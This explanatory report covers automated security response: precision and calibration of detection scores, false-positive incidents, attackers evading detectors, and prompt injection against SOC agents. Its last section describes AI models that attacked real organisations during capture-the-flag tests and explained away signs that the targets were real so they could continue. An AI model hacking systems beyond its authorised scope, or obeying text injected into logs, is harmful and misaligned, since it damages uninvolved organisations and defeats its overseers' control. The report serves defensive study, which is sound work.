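The figure doesn't measure missed attacks, and a vendor can usually raise precision by having its software act less often. Suppose Defender faced 1,000 attacks, isolated a device in the 99 most obvious ones and also isolated one harmless laptop. Its precision would be 99%, although it had not acted on the other 901 attacks.

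Microsoft does not say in its post how it measured the 99%, over what period or on how many isolations. It also does not define a wrong isolation. If an authorised tester attacks a laptop and Defender isolates it, Microsoft might count that as a success, while the laptop's user would not.

Somebody also had to decide which isolations were right. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), 12 employees of a working SOC reviewed real alarms from that SOC. They judged 83% of the cases correctly but could seldom justify their decisions properly. If reviewers were that accurate, and equally likely to err in either direction, a system with a true precision of 99% would appear to be only 82% precise, and one with a true precision of 1% would appear to be 18% precise. Checking a 99% claim therefore takes much better evidence, such as a full investigation of each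 device, than an analyst's quick opinion.

A customer would also need about 300 correct isolations in a row to be 95% confident that precision was at least 99%. Few companies will ever have that many, so a convincing check would have to pool results from many customers.

The QNET case can't provide that evidence, because it is a single isolation that Microsoft chose to publicise. The two detection engines that raised alerts there, which Microsoft calls "independent", may be separate software, but both reacted to activity on the same computer at the same moment. Their agreement would be fully independent evidence only if harmless activity that fooled one engine were no more likely than usual to fool the other.

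Precision can vary widely between automatic actions, as figures from outside Microsoft show. At the supercomputing centre, a router automatically blocked addresses that matched high-confidence attack patterns. Yang and colleagues linked 6.47 million alerts to these blocks. Of those alerts, 3.95 million (61%) concerned attack attempts, and the rest were benign triggers. True precision may have been lower, because the researchers counted an alert as benign only when they had clear evidence. The 61% is a share of alerts, not of blocked addresses, and blocking an address is a much simpler action than isolating a laptop.

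Li and colleagues report that Uber's system blocks leaks of passwords and other login data with 97.2% precision, which is much closer to Microsoft's result. This too is a company's figure for its own system, and a leaked password is probably easier to recognise than an intruder. In their survey, Ndichu and colleagues grade production evidence from vendors separately from peer-reviewed field trials, which is a sensible way to treat both companies' figures.

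### When a score can serve as p

Even if the 99% figure is correct, it is an average. Suppose Defender isolated 1,000 devices, 900 on very strong evidence with a 99.9% chance of being right, and 100 on weaker evidence with a 91% chance. Overall precision would be about 99%, but a team deciding about one of the weaker cases should use 91%, because the decision rule depends on the probability for that particular incident. A calibrated score can supply that probability.

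To check a score's calibration, a team collects past events with scores near 90%, investigates them and counts the real attacks. About 180 out of 200 such events should be real attacks. The team then repeats the count for other scores. A detector can rank events perfectly by likelihood of attack and still fail this test, for instance if only half the events it scores at 90% are real.

Chowdhury and Tanvir used a public set of network records and two common methods to correct two classifiers' raw scores into probabilities. For one classifier, they fitted an S-shaped curve. For the other, they used isotonic regression, which fits a series of rising steps so that a higher raw score never gets a lower probability.

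A calibrated score stays accurate only while real attacks make up about the same share of alerts as in the data used to calibrate it. Suppose engineers calibrated a score on data in which half the alerts were real, so that 0.9 meant odds of 9 to 1. If a company then uses the score where only one alert in 100 is real, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1. The same evidence now gives odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. Software that still treated the score as 90% would isolate devices that are probably not under attack. A team that knows what share of its alerts are real can make this adjustment, but calibrating on recent local alerts is safer because the harmless activity may differ too.

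A language model's stated confidence is harder to use. The model generates a figure such as "90% sure" as text, the same way it generates the rest of its answer. Its developer may have trained it to give sensible estimates in general, but it has no record of how often its verdicts were right on this company's network unless somebody supplies one.

Sometimes a model's confidence score carries no information, as with Canale's small model, which always gave 0.9. If 60% of its verdicts were right, a team could learn to read 0.9 as 60%, but the score still wouldn't help them tell strong cases from weak ones.

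If the stated confidence does vary, a team can calibrate it against the team's past alerts, then recheck the calibration whenever the model or its instructions change. The team can instead ignore the number and use the model's record on similar cases, such as how often its "malicious" verdicts were right when two separate sources of data supported them.

That record has to include alerts the model closed, or the team will never learn how often the model dismisses real attacks. Analysts can investigate a random sample of them, but a small sample proves little. If the model closes 1,000 alerts and analysts find nothing wrong in a sample of 50, as many as 58 of the 1,000 could still be real attacks.

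## What happens when software acts on a wrong identification

A wrong alert wastes some of an analyst's time, but when software acts on the alert, somebody else loses a file, an account or a machine, usually before anyone has checked. Sometimes the software misclassifies harmless activity, and sometimes an attacker causes the mistake on purpose, which calls for different precautions.

### The Entra lockouts of April 2025

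Early on Saturday 19 April 2025, people at many organisations couldn't sign in to their Microsoft accounts. Microsoft Entra ID, which checks users' identities for Microsoft's cloud products, had flagged the accounts for "leaked credentials". But Microsoft had no sign that anyone had stolen the credentials, according to the advisory quoted in BleepingComputer's *Microsoft Entra account lockouts caused by user token logging mishap* (2025).

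On Friday 18 April, Microsoft discovered that it had been logging refresh tokens for a small percentage of users. An application keeps a refresh token after a user signs in so that it can renew its access without asking for the password again. A thief could use the token in the same way, so Microsoft normally logs only metadata about tokens. Microsoft fixed the logging and invalidated the logged tokens as a precaution, which should only have made the users sign in again. By mistake, the procedure also generated alerts in Entra ID Protection, which estimates how likely it is that someone has taken over an account.

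The customers' own settings turned these alerts into lockouts. An organisation can set a policy that blocks users whose estimated risk reaches a certain level. One administrator, quoted in TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* (2025), said the alert alone had moved users' risk "from zero to high". People had therefore approved such blocks in advance, but nobody reviewed the individual blocks before they took effect. Organisations could have used a milder policy, described in Microsoft's documentation, that asks risky users to change their password securely and then lets them continue without an administrator's help.

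*An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025), by an administrator who lost access to his own account, gives the most precise timing. An unfamiliar Microsoft application called MACE Credential Revocation appeared in his organisation's directory at 05:00:42 UTC on Saturday and invalidated his tokens at 05:01. Many customers blamed the application, and a Microsoft engineer reportedly told one of them that it was to blame. This probably fits Microsoft's later explanation, since the application seems to have carried out the invalidation. Another customer heard that a regional outage was responsible, though there was no record of one.

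Nobody outside Microsoft knows how many accounts were affected. An earlier BleepingComputer report quotes an administrator on Reddit who said about a third of his company's accounts had been locked. It also quotes a security provider that received over 20,000 notifications overnight about its customers. Office 365 for IT Pros had one blocked account. The Reddit claims are unverified, and a notification isn't necessarily a lockout, but the problem was clearly widespread.

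An analyst would have had good reason to doubt the alerts, because the accounts in that report had unique passwords, multi-factor authentication and no suspicious sign-ins. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) adds that the lockouts also affected people who signed in without passwords. Checking the alerts against this kind of evidence might have prevented many of the lockouts, and an hourly cap would have limited the rest.

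A single account was easy to restore by having the user reset the password or an administrator mark the user as safe. Restoring hundreds was harder because some of the flagged accounts might really have been compromised. Microsoft offers a script that dismisses the risk for every flagged user at once, but it would also clear any accounts that were compromised. Petri recommends checking when each user's risk rating last changed and clearing only the accounts affected by this incident.

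Microsoft's advisory appears to have given the wrong day for the false alerts. It dated them to between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on Sunday 20 April, a day later than customers' records. The security company Field Effect repeated those times in *Issue in Microsoft's "leaked credentials" feature triggers widespread lockouts* (2025) and told customers to ignore alerts from that period and investigate any others. A team that followed this advice would have investigated Saturday's false alarms and ignored any alert about a real theft during those hours on Sunday.

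Security teams spent hours of a holiday weekend on the false alarms, according to Field Effect. According to Office 365 for IT Pros, the holiday helped because administrators had time to fix accounts while few people needed to use them.

### Deleted shortcuts, missing certificates and delayed email

In January 2023, Microsoft Defender deleted harmless Windows shortcuts, the small files behind the icons in the Start menu and taskbar. Woodgate (2023), in *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions*, explains that a faulty update made one of Defender's rules match these files. The rule is meant to stop macros, small programs inside Office documents, from calling certain Windows functions directly. Defender deleted the shortcuts on computers that had the rule in block mode, but only recorded the matches where administrators had left it in audit mode.

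The programs were still there, but many users couldn't find them without the shortcuts. According to Microsoft's notices, as relayed by the service provider AppRiver (2023), the problem began at 08:51 UTC on 13 January and the corrected update came at 18:03, about nine hours later. An administrator who noticed the problem in between could prevent further deletions by switching the rule to audit mode, but neither this nor the corrected update restored the missing shortcuts.

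The next day, Microsoft published a script that could recreate Start menu shortcuts for many, but not all, of the affected programs. ITPro's *Microsoft releases scripts to restore shortcuts deleted in faulty Windows Defender update* reports that some users found Microsoft's scripts problematic and wrote their own. Later versions of Microsoft's script looked for copies of the deleted shortcuts in Windows' automatic disk snapshots, which helped only if a snapshot existed. Microsoft closed the incident on 19 January, nearly six days after it began, and was still improving the script on 23 January.

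Microsoft promised better testing, faster detection of such faults and a change to stop the rule from removing files outside its intended scope. The last measure is especially useful because it doesn't depend on accurate detection. A rule about macros doesn't need to delete shortcuts, so Defender could block the deletion even when the rule matches a shortcut.

A similar mistake in May 2026 was easier to reverse. *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* (iTnews, 2026) describes an update that made Defender treat two DigiCert root certificates as a severe threat. Computers use root certificates to check the identity of websites and software publishers. Researchers suspected a link to a recent theft at DigiCert, but the thieves had not compromised these two certificates, and Microsoft had not explained the error when iTnews published the article. Defender had quarantined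 the certificates, so a later update could restore them without each user having to find a copy.

Quarantine can still do harm when timing matters, because an email about a deadline is of little use after the deadline. Ubirata Online's *Exchange Online flags legitimate emails as phishing* describes an incident that began on 5 February 2026, when a new rule for detecting malicious web addresses made Microsoft's email service quarantine legitimate messages. The problem continued for days while Microsoft released the messages, though administrators could look through the quarantine themselves. According to Geo News' *Microsoft's email security update sparks global communication issues*, it affected both incoming and outgoing email.

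A rule caused the email failure, but Ubirata Online also mentions an earlier failure in which a machine-learning model wrongly marked messages from Gmail accounts as spam. There seems to be no comparably detailed public account of an AI agent in a SOC cutting off the wrong system. This absence is weak evidence that agents are safe, because companies seldom publish such mistakes and many still require approval for an agent's actions. e2e-assure, a company that sells SOC services, warns that wrongly containing one important production system could set back a customer's AI programme by years, because the people who run that system would no longer trust the AI.

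### Why the CrowdStrike outage is a different failure

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 did more damage than any of the cases above, but the software had not mistaken anything harmless for a threat. People often cite the outage as an example of automated defence going wrong.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike distributed a small file to help its EDR software on Windows computers recognise a new attack technique. An error in the file made the software read memory it was not allowed to access, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices had already crashed. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download a correction, so technicians had to repair them one by one.

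The crash happened before the software had assessed any threat, so neither a higher confidence threshold for containment nor having an analyst approve each containment would have prevented it. CrowdStrike needed to test the file better and release it more slowly.

Staged release is the one lesson that carries over. A vendor sends a change to a small group of computers, checks that they still work, and then sends it to larger groups. This works as well for a detection rule that identifies the wrong things as for a file that crashes Windows. If a vendor with a million computers to update sends a faulty deletion rule to 1% of them and notices the fault before going further, 10,000 computers lose files instead of a million. A SOC can do the same with a new model or new instructions for an AI agent, for example by letting the new version act on only 20 laptops for the first week.

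Staged release leaves computers in the later groups without the new protection for longer. Vendors are most tempted to skip the stages when an attack is spreading. The same pressure affects software repairs. Singh, in *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*, reports that US officials suspected a series of outages came from organisations hurrying to fix flaws that AI had found, sometimes with several updates at once. This cause was not established, and Microsoft, one of the affected companies, blamed server problems.

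### Making an attack look harmless

Vendors can measure how often their software makes mistakes when nobody is trying to fool it, and can expect roughly the same error rate next month. But an attacker looks for cases where the software fails and exploits them repeatedly. An attacker can often buy the same security product as the victim and keep altering a program until the product no longer flags it. A detector that catches 99% of known malware may catch none of the versions altered this way.

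Attackers can try to evade a classifier by changing features that affect the score but not what the program does. Canale found that the classifier MalConv flagged many harmless programs because they came from an unfamiliar compiler. An attacker could try the reverse and build malware with tools that the model associates with harmless software. Attackers can also use ordinary administration tools, or spread out their activity so that each event looks unimportant.

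An intruder can gradually shift a baseline that updates itself. In the earlier example, the user of the accounts laptop averaged 8 logins a day with a standard deviation of 2, so 14 logins would trigger an alert. The busiest of the ten days had 11, so an intruder who made two extra logins each day would stay below the limit. After ten days, if the user's own pattern stayed the same, the average would be 10 and the alert would come only at 16 logins. The intruder could then add a little more. A fixed baseline from a trusted period would reveal this, but it would also raise false alarms whenever the user's job changed.

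Software that closes alerts automatically makes evasion more valuable, because an attacker only has to fool the software. If analysts saw every alert, the attacker would have to fool a person too. Random checks of closed alerts help because an attacker can't know in advance which ones an analyst will examine.

### Making a harmless party look hostile

An attacker can also trigger an automatic response to harm someone else. Many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone who knows a username may be able to lock its owner out by deliberately entering wrong ones. Some kinds of network traffic carry a sender's address that the recipient can't verify. An attacker who forges a customer's address on hostile traffic could make a company's firewall block that customer.

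The attacker needs no access to the account or the customer's machine, because the lockout itself does the damage. A company should also rely less on a detector's past record when such an attack is possible. Suppose 80% of the alerts about a payroll account have been real, but those alerts came on ordinary days, when nobody was trying to provoke a lockout. An attacker who wants to stop the salaries will create a false alert two hours before the bank's deadline, and the yearly average gives little idea of how far to trust that alert.

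The best protection is evidence that an outsider can't forge. According to Petri, MACE checks whether users' password hashes appear in leaked data. An attacker would need the real password to fake a match, and the account would then really be at risk. The April 2025 alerts were wrong because the token procedure triggered them, not a password match.

The harm from a wrong identification also depends on what the software does next. If someone guesses passwords from one address, the software can block that address without locking the account. Before blocking an address, it can require a completed two-way connection, which is much harder to fake than a single message. A company can also protect the addresses of essential suppliers and make blocks expire quickly to limit the harm from mistaken ones. None of this helps much if an attacker has taken over a supplier's machine. The software then has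 the correct address for the hostile traffic, but blocking it still interrupts the supplier's legitimate business.

### Prompt injection through logs and emails

Attackers can also change what a language model does by placing text in data it will read. This is called prompt injection. A model receives its instructions and the records it is examining as one stream of text, and it can't reliably distinguish between them.

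SOCs are unusually exposed to prompt injection because attackers write much of the text that SOCs examine. An intruder chooses the words in an email, the name of a file and sometimes the username in a failed login. The SIEM stores this text, and an AI agent may read it while investigating an alert. Injected instructions could lead the agent to dismiss the alert, send confidential records to an outsider or recommend blocking an innocent user.

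Attackers have begun to write malware containing text meant to make AI models report it as harmless. *In the Wild: Malware Prototype with Embedded Prompt Injection* (Check Point Research, 2025) describes one such program. The attempt failed against both OpenAI models that Check Point tested, o3 and GPT-4.1, but the program seemed unfinished, and more developed versions may succeed.

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) showed in *Cybersecurity AI: Hacking the AI Hackers via Prompt Injection* that a hostile web server could take over an AI agent that was testing it for weaknesses. They added several layers of filtering to the agent in response.

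#### Success rates and defences

In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US AI Safety Institute tested an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for office tasks such as handling email. The strongest existing hijacking attack succeeded 11% of the time, but a new attack developed for that agent succeeded 81% of the time. A low success rate for known attacks is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe.

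Repeating an attack also raised the average success rate, from 57% on a single attempt to 80% after 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed, so the agent must have resisted some attacks consistently. An intruder on a company's network can make hundreds of attempts by writing log entries, but the failed ones stay in the log, where an analyst can find them.

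Published defences have a poor record against attackers who adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers designed attacks for each defence, those attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

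These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may resist better. It is also uncertain how well the figures apply to agents in SOCs. Ndichu and colleagues found persistent gaps in research on how alert-screening systems withstand deliberate attacks, and none of the seven related surveys they compared with their own covered the topic. They recommend measuring resistance to prompt injection and auditing what an agent's tools allow it to do.

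Because filters can fail, e2e-assure advises companies to manage the remaining risk through design. It says this advice is close to that of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The e2e-assure rule sets autonomy for each class of action rather than for each agent, so it resembles a limit based on consequences.

Limited permissions can stop an agent that follows injected instructions from disabling accounts, but not from wrongly dismissing an alert. One way to guard against wrong dismissals is to give the untrusted email to a separate model that has no tools and can answer only from a fixed list, such as "yes", "no" or "unclear" when asked whether the email requests a payment. The agent with the tools receives only the answers, so injected text might still change an answer but can't give the agent new instructions. Another way is to send the most serious alerts straight to analysts, as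 Canale did, so that text in the records can't cause the model to close them.

### Hospitals and industrial plants

Wrong containment can do much more harm where computers support patients or control machinery. In April 2010, a faulty update made McAfee's antivirus software treat an essential Windows file as a virus and quarantine it. Computers around the world restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections. Some hospitals in Rhode Island stopped accepting emergency patients without serious injuries and postponed operations, a delay that repairing the computers couldn't undo.

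Both wrong actions and attacks do more harm in hospitals and plants, so higher stakes alone don't settle whether software should wait. If both kinds of harm were a hundred times greater, the decision rule's threshold would stay the same. But cutting off a hospital or plant system often causes the same interruption the defenders want to prevent.

Suppose deliberately stopping a production line loses four hours of output, while an attack that reached its controllers would stop it for two weeks, or 336 hours. An engineer could contain the attack without stopping the line, but there is a 10% chance that a real attack would reach the controllers first. If p is the probability that the attack is real, waiting for the engineer loses 0.10 × 336 × p, or 33.6p hours, on average. Stopping the line immediately loses four hours whether or not the attack is real, so it is better if p is above 4 / 33.6,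 or about 12%.

If the attack has only a 1% chance of reaching the controllers in that time, waiting loses at most 3.36 hours on average. Stopping the line is therefore the worse choice, even if the software's confidence in the attack is 100%. High enough confidence will usually justify isolating an accounts laptop, because isolating it disrupts so little. Before stopping the production line, the team also has to know how close the attack is to the controllers and whether the engineer has a less disruptive option.

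Software that shut down a fuel pipeline because of a false alarm could cause a shortage like the one that followed the Colonial Pipeline attack in May 2021. Criminals put ransomware on the business computers of Colonial, which supplies fuel to much of the eastern United States. The attack was real, and people at the company decided to shut down the pipeline as a precaution. By the time they restarted it five days later, filling stations in several states had run out of fuel.

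The same delay in reversing a mistake can also do more harm in a plant than in an office. A payroll clerk can usually wait an hour to get a laptop back. An operator who can't see the pressure in a tank for one minute may have to shut down the process, and restarting it could take a day. An attacker who can't reach the controllers might try to trigger the security software into disconnecting them. Plants can reduce this risk by separating the office and control networks in advance and ensuring the equipment can run without the connection. Software could then cut the link between the two networks without stopping production.

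### Undoing the action and its effects

Software can make an action easier to undo by keeping whatever it removes. Defender could restore the certificates in 2026 because it had quarantined them, but it could not restore all the shortcuts it deleted in 2023. If the software doesn't need to destroy something immediately, it should keep a copy and leave permanent deletion to a person.

The people responsible must also be able to reverse many actions at once without releasing real threats. After the Entra lockouts, this required an accurate record of which accounts the faulty procedure had affected. It also required an administrator who could still sign in, which is a good reason to keep an emergency account outside automatic blocking policies.

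Even a perfect reversal leaves some effects. Unblocking the accounts didn't give security teams back the hours they had lost, and a released email still arrives late. A company that tests its ability to undo containment should therefore measure how long it takes before people can work again, and ask them what they missed in the meantime.

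## Acting against systems that belong to someone else

A company that wrongly isolates the accounts laptop loses some work but can reconnect the machine. The last response on the analyst's list, striking at the outside address, would instead harm whoever owns the machine there. This could mean entering that machine to see who is using it, deleting the payroll files it has received, or knocking it offline. The company can't reconnect somebody else's server, and it may never learn what the owner used it for.

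### Who is behind an address

Attribution means working out who is responsible for an attack. For the accounts laptop, an analyst would have to find out which address the laptop contacted, which machine was using that address, who owns the machine and who was controlling it at the time. She can get only the first of these from her firewall's records.

Attackers seldom work from their own computers. They go through hijacked machines, such as a dentist's server or a home router, so a victim who traces the attack often finds another victim. They also rent shared hosting, where one server and address may carry hundreds of unrelated websites. Internet providers often put many customers behind a single address or give an address to a different customer the next day. A cloud server an attacker rented in the morning may have a new tenant by the afternoon.

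Inside the company, the analyst has much better evidence. EDR shows what ran on the laptop, the inventory shows who uses it, and she can phone that person. She also doesn't need to know whether the user is guilty, because the company owns the laptop. If an intruder controls it, isolating it is right even though the user is a victim. She has no right to touch the outside machine, even if she has correctly identified it as the source of the attack.

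Some attackers plant false evidence about who they are. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces that pointed to North Korean hackers, but US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. An AI agent could collect such clues faster than an analyst, but the attacker would still have chosen to leave many of them.

### The seizure of No-IP's domains

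Acting on a correct list of hostile addresses can still disrupt legitimate ones. In 2014 Microsoft cut off millions of legitimate hostnames while trying to stop about 18,000 that it believed criminals were using.

The names belonged to customers of No-IP, a dynamic DNS service run by a company in Reno, Nevada. Dynamic DNS keeps a name pointing to the same computer even when the computer's numeric address changes. Most users of such services want to reach their home computers from elsewhere (Krebs on Security, 2014). The criminals behind two malware families, njrat and njw0rm, used No-IP so that infected computers could always find the criminals' servers.

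On 26 June a federal court in Nevada gave Microsoft temporary control of No-IP's domains. According to CRN's *Microsoft Gives Back Some Domains Seized From No-IP.com*, Microsoft wanted 18,472 names but took over 23 whole domains, which also included names used by No-IP's other customers. It planned to block the names on its list and let all other traffic through. Lemos (2014) reports that Microsoft took control on 30 June without notifying No-IP, and that a technical fault then stopped legitimate users from getting through.

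No-IP reported in *Details on Microsoft Takeover* that nearly 5 million names stopped working and 1.8 million customer websites and devices became unreachable. The EFF, a digital rights group, calculated that the seizure was 99.6% overbroad, since the roughly 18,000 names on Microsoft's list are only 0.4% of 5 million. That calculation assumes every name on the list was hostile. Microsoft had identified individual names but acted on entire domains, so its plan depended on the filter, which failed. A SOC might act in a similar way by cutting off a file server to stop one account.

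A judge had approved Microsoft's seizure of 23 No-IP domains, which is a stronger form of human approval than any SOC requires, but the judge had heard only Microsoft's side. No-IP could have told the court how many customers relied on the domains, and it could have switched off the listed names itself without touching the rest. The court order made the seizure lawful, but a judge who hears only one party can't easily tell whether its technical plan will work.

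Reversing the seizure took longer than carrying it out. No-IP says that Microsoft began returning the domains after two days, when it could not restore service to innocent customers. By that Thursday morning No-IP had 18 of the 23 domains back, and the last users were back online nearly a week after the seizure. The two companies settled. No-IP said in a statement, reproduced in Techdirt's *After Microsoft Returns All Of No-IP's Seized Domains And Settles Lawsuit* (2014), that it hoped Microsoft would in future report abuse through the appropriate channels.

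### The law on striking back

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, or to damage a computer by sending it code or commands. The Act applies to almost every computer on the internet, including an attacker's own. People who suffer a loss can often sue as well. The Act makes an exception for lawfully authorised work by police and intelligence agencies, but not for a company defending itself. The accounts department's employer may block the outside address at its own firewall, because that changes only its own equipment. If it logged in to the machine at that address, even just to look, it would probably be breaking the law.

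Congress has considered an exception for victims. Representative Tom Graves introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019, but the full House never voted on either bill. The 2019 version would have given victims a defence against criminal charges if they entered an attacker's computer to identify the attacker, interrupt the attack or watch what the attacker did. They would have had to notify the FBI first, and they could still have been sued.

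The defence would not have covered a victim who deliberately broke into an innocent party's computer that the attacker was working through. Victims would therefore have had to know who owned a machine before breaking into it, although many would have been breaking in to find that out.

In August 2025, Representative David Schweikert introduced a newer proposal, the Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act, under which the government would choose the targets. The president could license private parties to act against foreign cybercrime groups, and licence holders would have to post a bond. The bill would revive letters of marque, the commissions that once allowed private ships to attack an enemy's shipping. Congress does not appear to have passed it. For now, a US company that wants to act against someone else's system needs the owner's consent or a court order like Microsoft's.

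In May 2025 Japan's parliament passed an active cyber defence law that lets the police, and in the most serious cases the Self-Defense Forces, enter and disable servers used in attacks. The law gives companies no right to strike back. The police and the Self-Defense Forces normally need prior approval from a new independent commission, but in an emergency they can act first and notify it afterwards. If the server is abroad, they must also consult the foreign minister. The law is coming into force in stages and is due to be fully in operation in 2027.

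### The case for private counter-action

People who want companies to have more freedom point out that the alternatives achieve little. Police forces have few specialists, and many attackers live in countries that won't arrest them. The victim has the freshest evidence. An analyst who sees payroll files leaving for an outside server might be able to delete them there before anyone copies them again, whereas a request to a foreign police force could take months. Some technology companies also know more about particular criminal groups than most governments do. An attacker who loses nothing when an attack fails can also try again.

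Blocking the address already protects the company from that machine, so the best argument for disabling the machine is usually that doing so would protect other people. As an invented example, suppose a team is 95% sure that it has the right address and, if so, 90% sure that the same machine is still using that address. In 30% of such cases, the machine belongs to the attacker and nobody else relies on it. Disabling the machine would have a 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%, chance of interrupting the attack. The chance of hitting only the attacker would be 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.30, or about 26%, so a bystander would lose a machine in the other 74% of cases.

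If losing the machine costs a bystander $50,000 on average, the expected harm is about $37,000. If the strike saves each of the attacker's victims $1,000, it would do more good than harm if the machine was being used against at least 44 victims. Attacks on that scale are common. Microsoft said that criminals had used No-IP's service to infect and steal from more than 7.4 million Windows users.

#### Error, escalation and liability

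The calculation depends on figures the team can only guess, because it doesn't know how many other victims there are or what a stranger's machine is for. If the machine runs a clinic's appointment system, $50,000 may be far too low. The savings also shrink if the attacker has a spare server ready, as organised groups often do.

The company also wouldn't pay the $37,000 unless somebody sued it. It has good reason to estimate the cost carefully before cutting off its own order server, but much less reason when the cost falls on a stranger in another country. Software that counted only the company's own losses would recommend striking almost every time.

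A strike can also make a conflict worse. An attacker who notices it may start destroying data instead of copying it. If the machine belongs to a foreign government, that government could mistake the strike for an act of the United States. A strike could also interfere with a police investigation if officers are already watching the machine to find out who controls it. Automation adds to these risks. If two companies' systems each classified the other's counter-attack as a new attack, they could exchange many strikes before anyone noticed. An attacker could also cause an automated system to strike a third party, just as attackers can trigger automatic blocks.

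Even if US law changed, the company could still be prosecuted in other countries. Many of them also make unauthorised access a crime, and a licence from the US president would not bind their courts.

The firm that hosts the outside machine can often stop the attack with fewer mistakes, because it knows which customer is using which address and can cut off that customer without affecting the others. Supporters of private action reply that some hosting firms ignore complaints, and that a few promise to do so to attract criminals. That is a good reason for court orders and for state powers like Japan's, but a weaker reason to let each victim decide for itself, and a still weaker one to let the victim's software decide.

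### AI agents that entered real organisations

In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises, in which testers hide a piece of information on a practice network and the model has to break in and find it. Nobody had told the models to attack the real organisations.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how models entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. Anthropic found the incidents after it began a review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, which had a different cause.

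Other developers had used Irregular's exercises too. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that its models had entered a real website during one of them. The next day, Meta said its Muse Spark 1.1 model had entered an outside service (Griffin and Metz, *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*). Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems, but only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it (Hindustan Times, *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*). In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident of its own, from January 2026.

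The table shows why each model treated a real organisation as part of its exercise, as far as the companies have explained it.

| Model | Why it treated a real organisation as within scope | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus 4.7 | The organisation had nearly the same name as the fictional target, and the model could reach it | Anthropic, in July |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | The model said it was in a simulation and explained away signs that it was not | Anthropic, in July |
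| Anthropic's internal research model | The model decided that it was on a complete copy of the internet | Anthropic, in July |
| An early version of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | Its real target had become unreachable, and it assumed that another machine it could reach belonged to the exercise | Anthropic, in August |
| OpenAI's models | A real website had the fictional target's name, and the models had been told they had no internet access | Irregular |
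| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta has blamed the open connection but has not explained the model's reasoning | Irregular |
| Google's Gemini | One organisation had the fictional target's name, and Google says the model thought all three were within scope | Google has not said, but Irregular says it notified the developers in late July |

These seven failures are related. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all the developers' disclosures to the same underlying problem. In the scenario it describes most fully, Irregular's engineers had chosen a fictional company name, and their check for real companies with that name missed a little-known domain. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, but outsiders can't verify this, and a critic quoted by The Record complained that an outside reader couldn't falsify anything in Irregular's account.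 Still, models from four developers made much the same mistake, so the cause is unlikely to be a quirk of one company's training.

#### A real target and a permitted one

In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the test setup. It said the models had been told they had no internet access and so, "arguably reasonably", took real systems for simulated ones. In its later assessment, Anthropic partly withdrew this explanation and said it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue.

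While the internal research model was trying to work out whether the internet it could reach was real, it classed 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system. A separate copy of the model classed 66% of the same evidence that way when Anthropic showed it piece by piece. The original model eventually recognised a real company and stopped, but this may have been luck. When Anthropic reran the exercise from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

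Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that it was allowed to attack it. Asked follow-up questions at various points in the run, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. When Anthropic asked who had granted that authorisation and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that it had none.

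Anthropic then changed what the model saw and measured how often it went on to act against the company, even just by reading data.

| What Anthropic added | How often the model acted against the company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly always only reading |
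| A message from the operator that access was prohibited | 0% |

Better evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, because Opus 4.7 had already identified it as real. The model stopped when somebody told it it had no permission. Checking only whether a target is real would therefore have failed here.

The instructions should have specified what the models could attack, but the two companies describe them differently. Irregular says the instructions included the fictional target's name and internal addresses. Anthropic says none of its prompts defined which systems were in scope or limited where the model could search. Both may be right, since a prompt can identify a target without telling the model to leave other systems alone.

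#### Who noticed, and how late

None of the developers has said that an affected organisation raised the alarm. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Representative Casar points out that the earliest of the first three incidents went undetected for about three months, and doubts that Anthropic's systems would ever have caught them. The fourth took about seven months to find because Anthropic's first search had missed the relevant records. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

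Irregular explains that its logs are full of attacks because the exercise asks for them. Ordinary detectors flag most of the models' assigned work, so one attack on the wrong organisation is hard to pick out. In effect, this reverses the usual base rate problem, since attacks are common and the rare event is an attack on someone who never agreed to it.

A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had better monitoring. OpenAI reports that AISI started the test on 25 July and identified activity outside the test's scope on 28 July, after noticing unusual data transfers. AISI contained the activity within about an hour.

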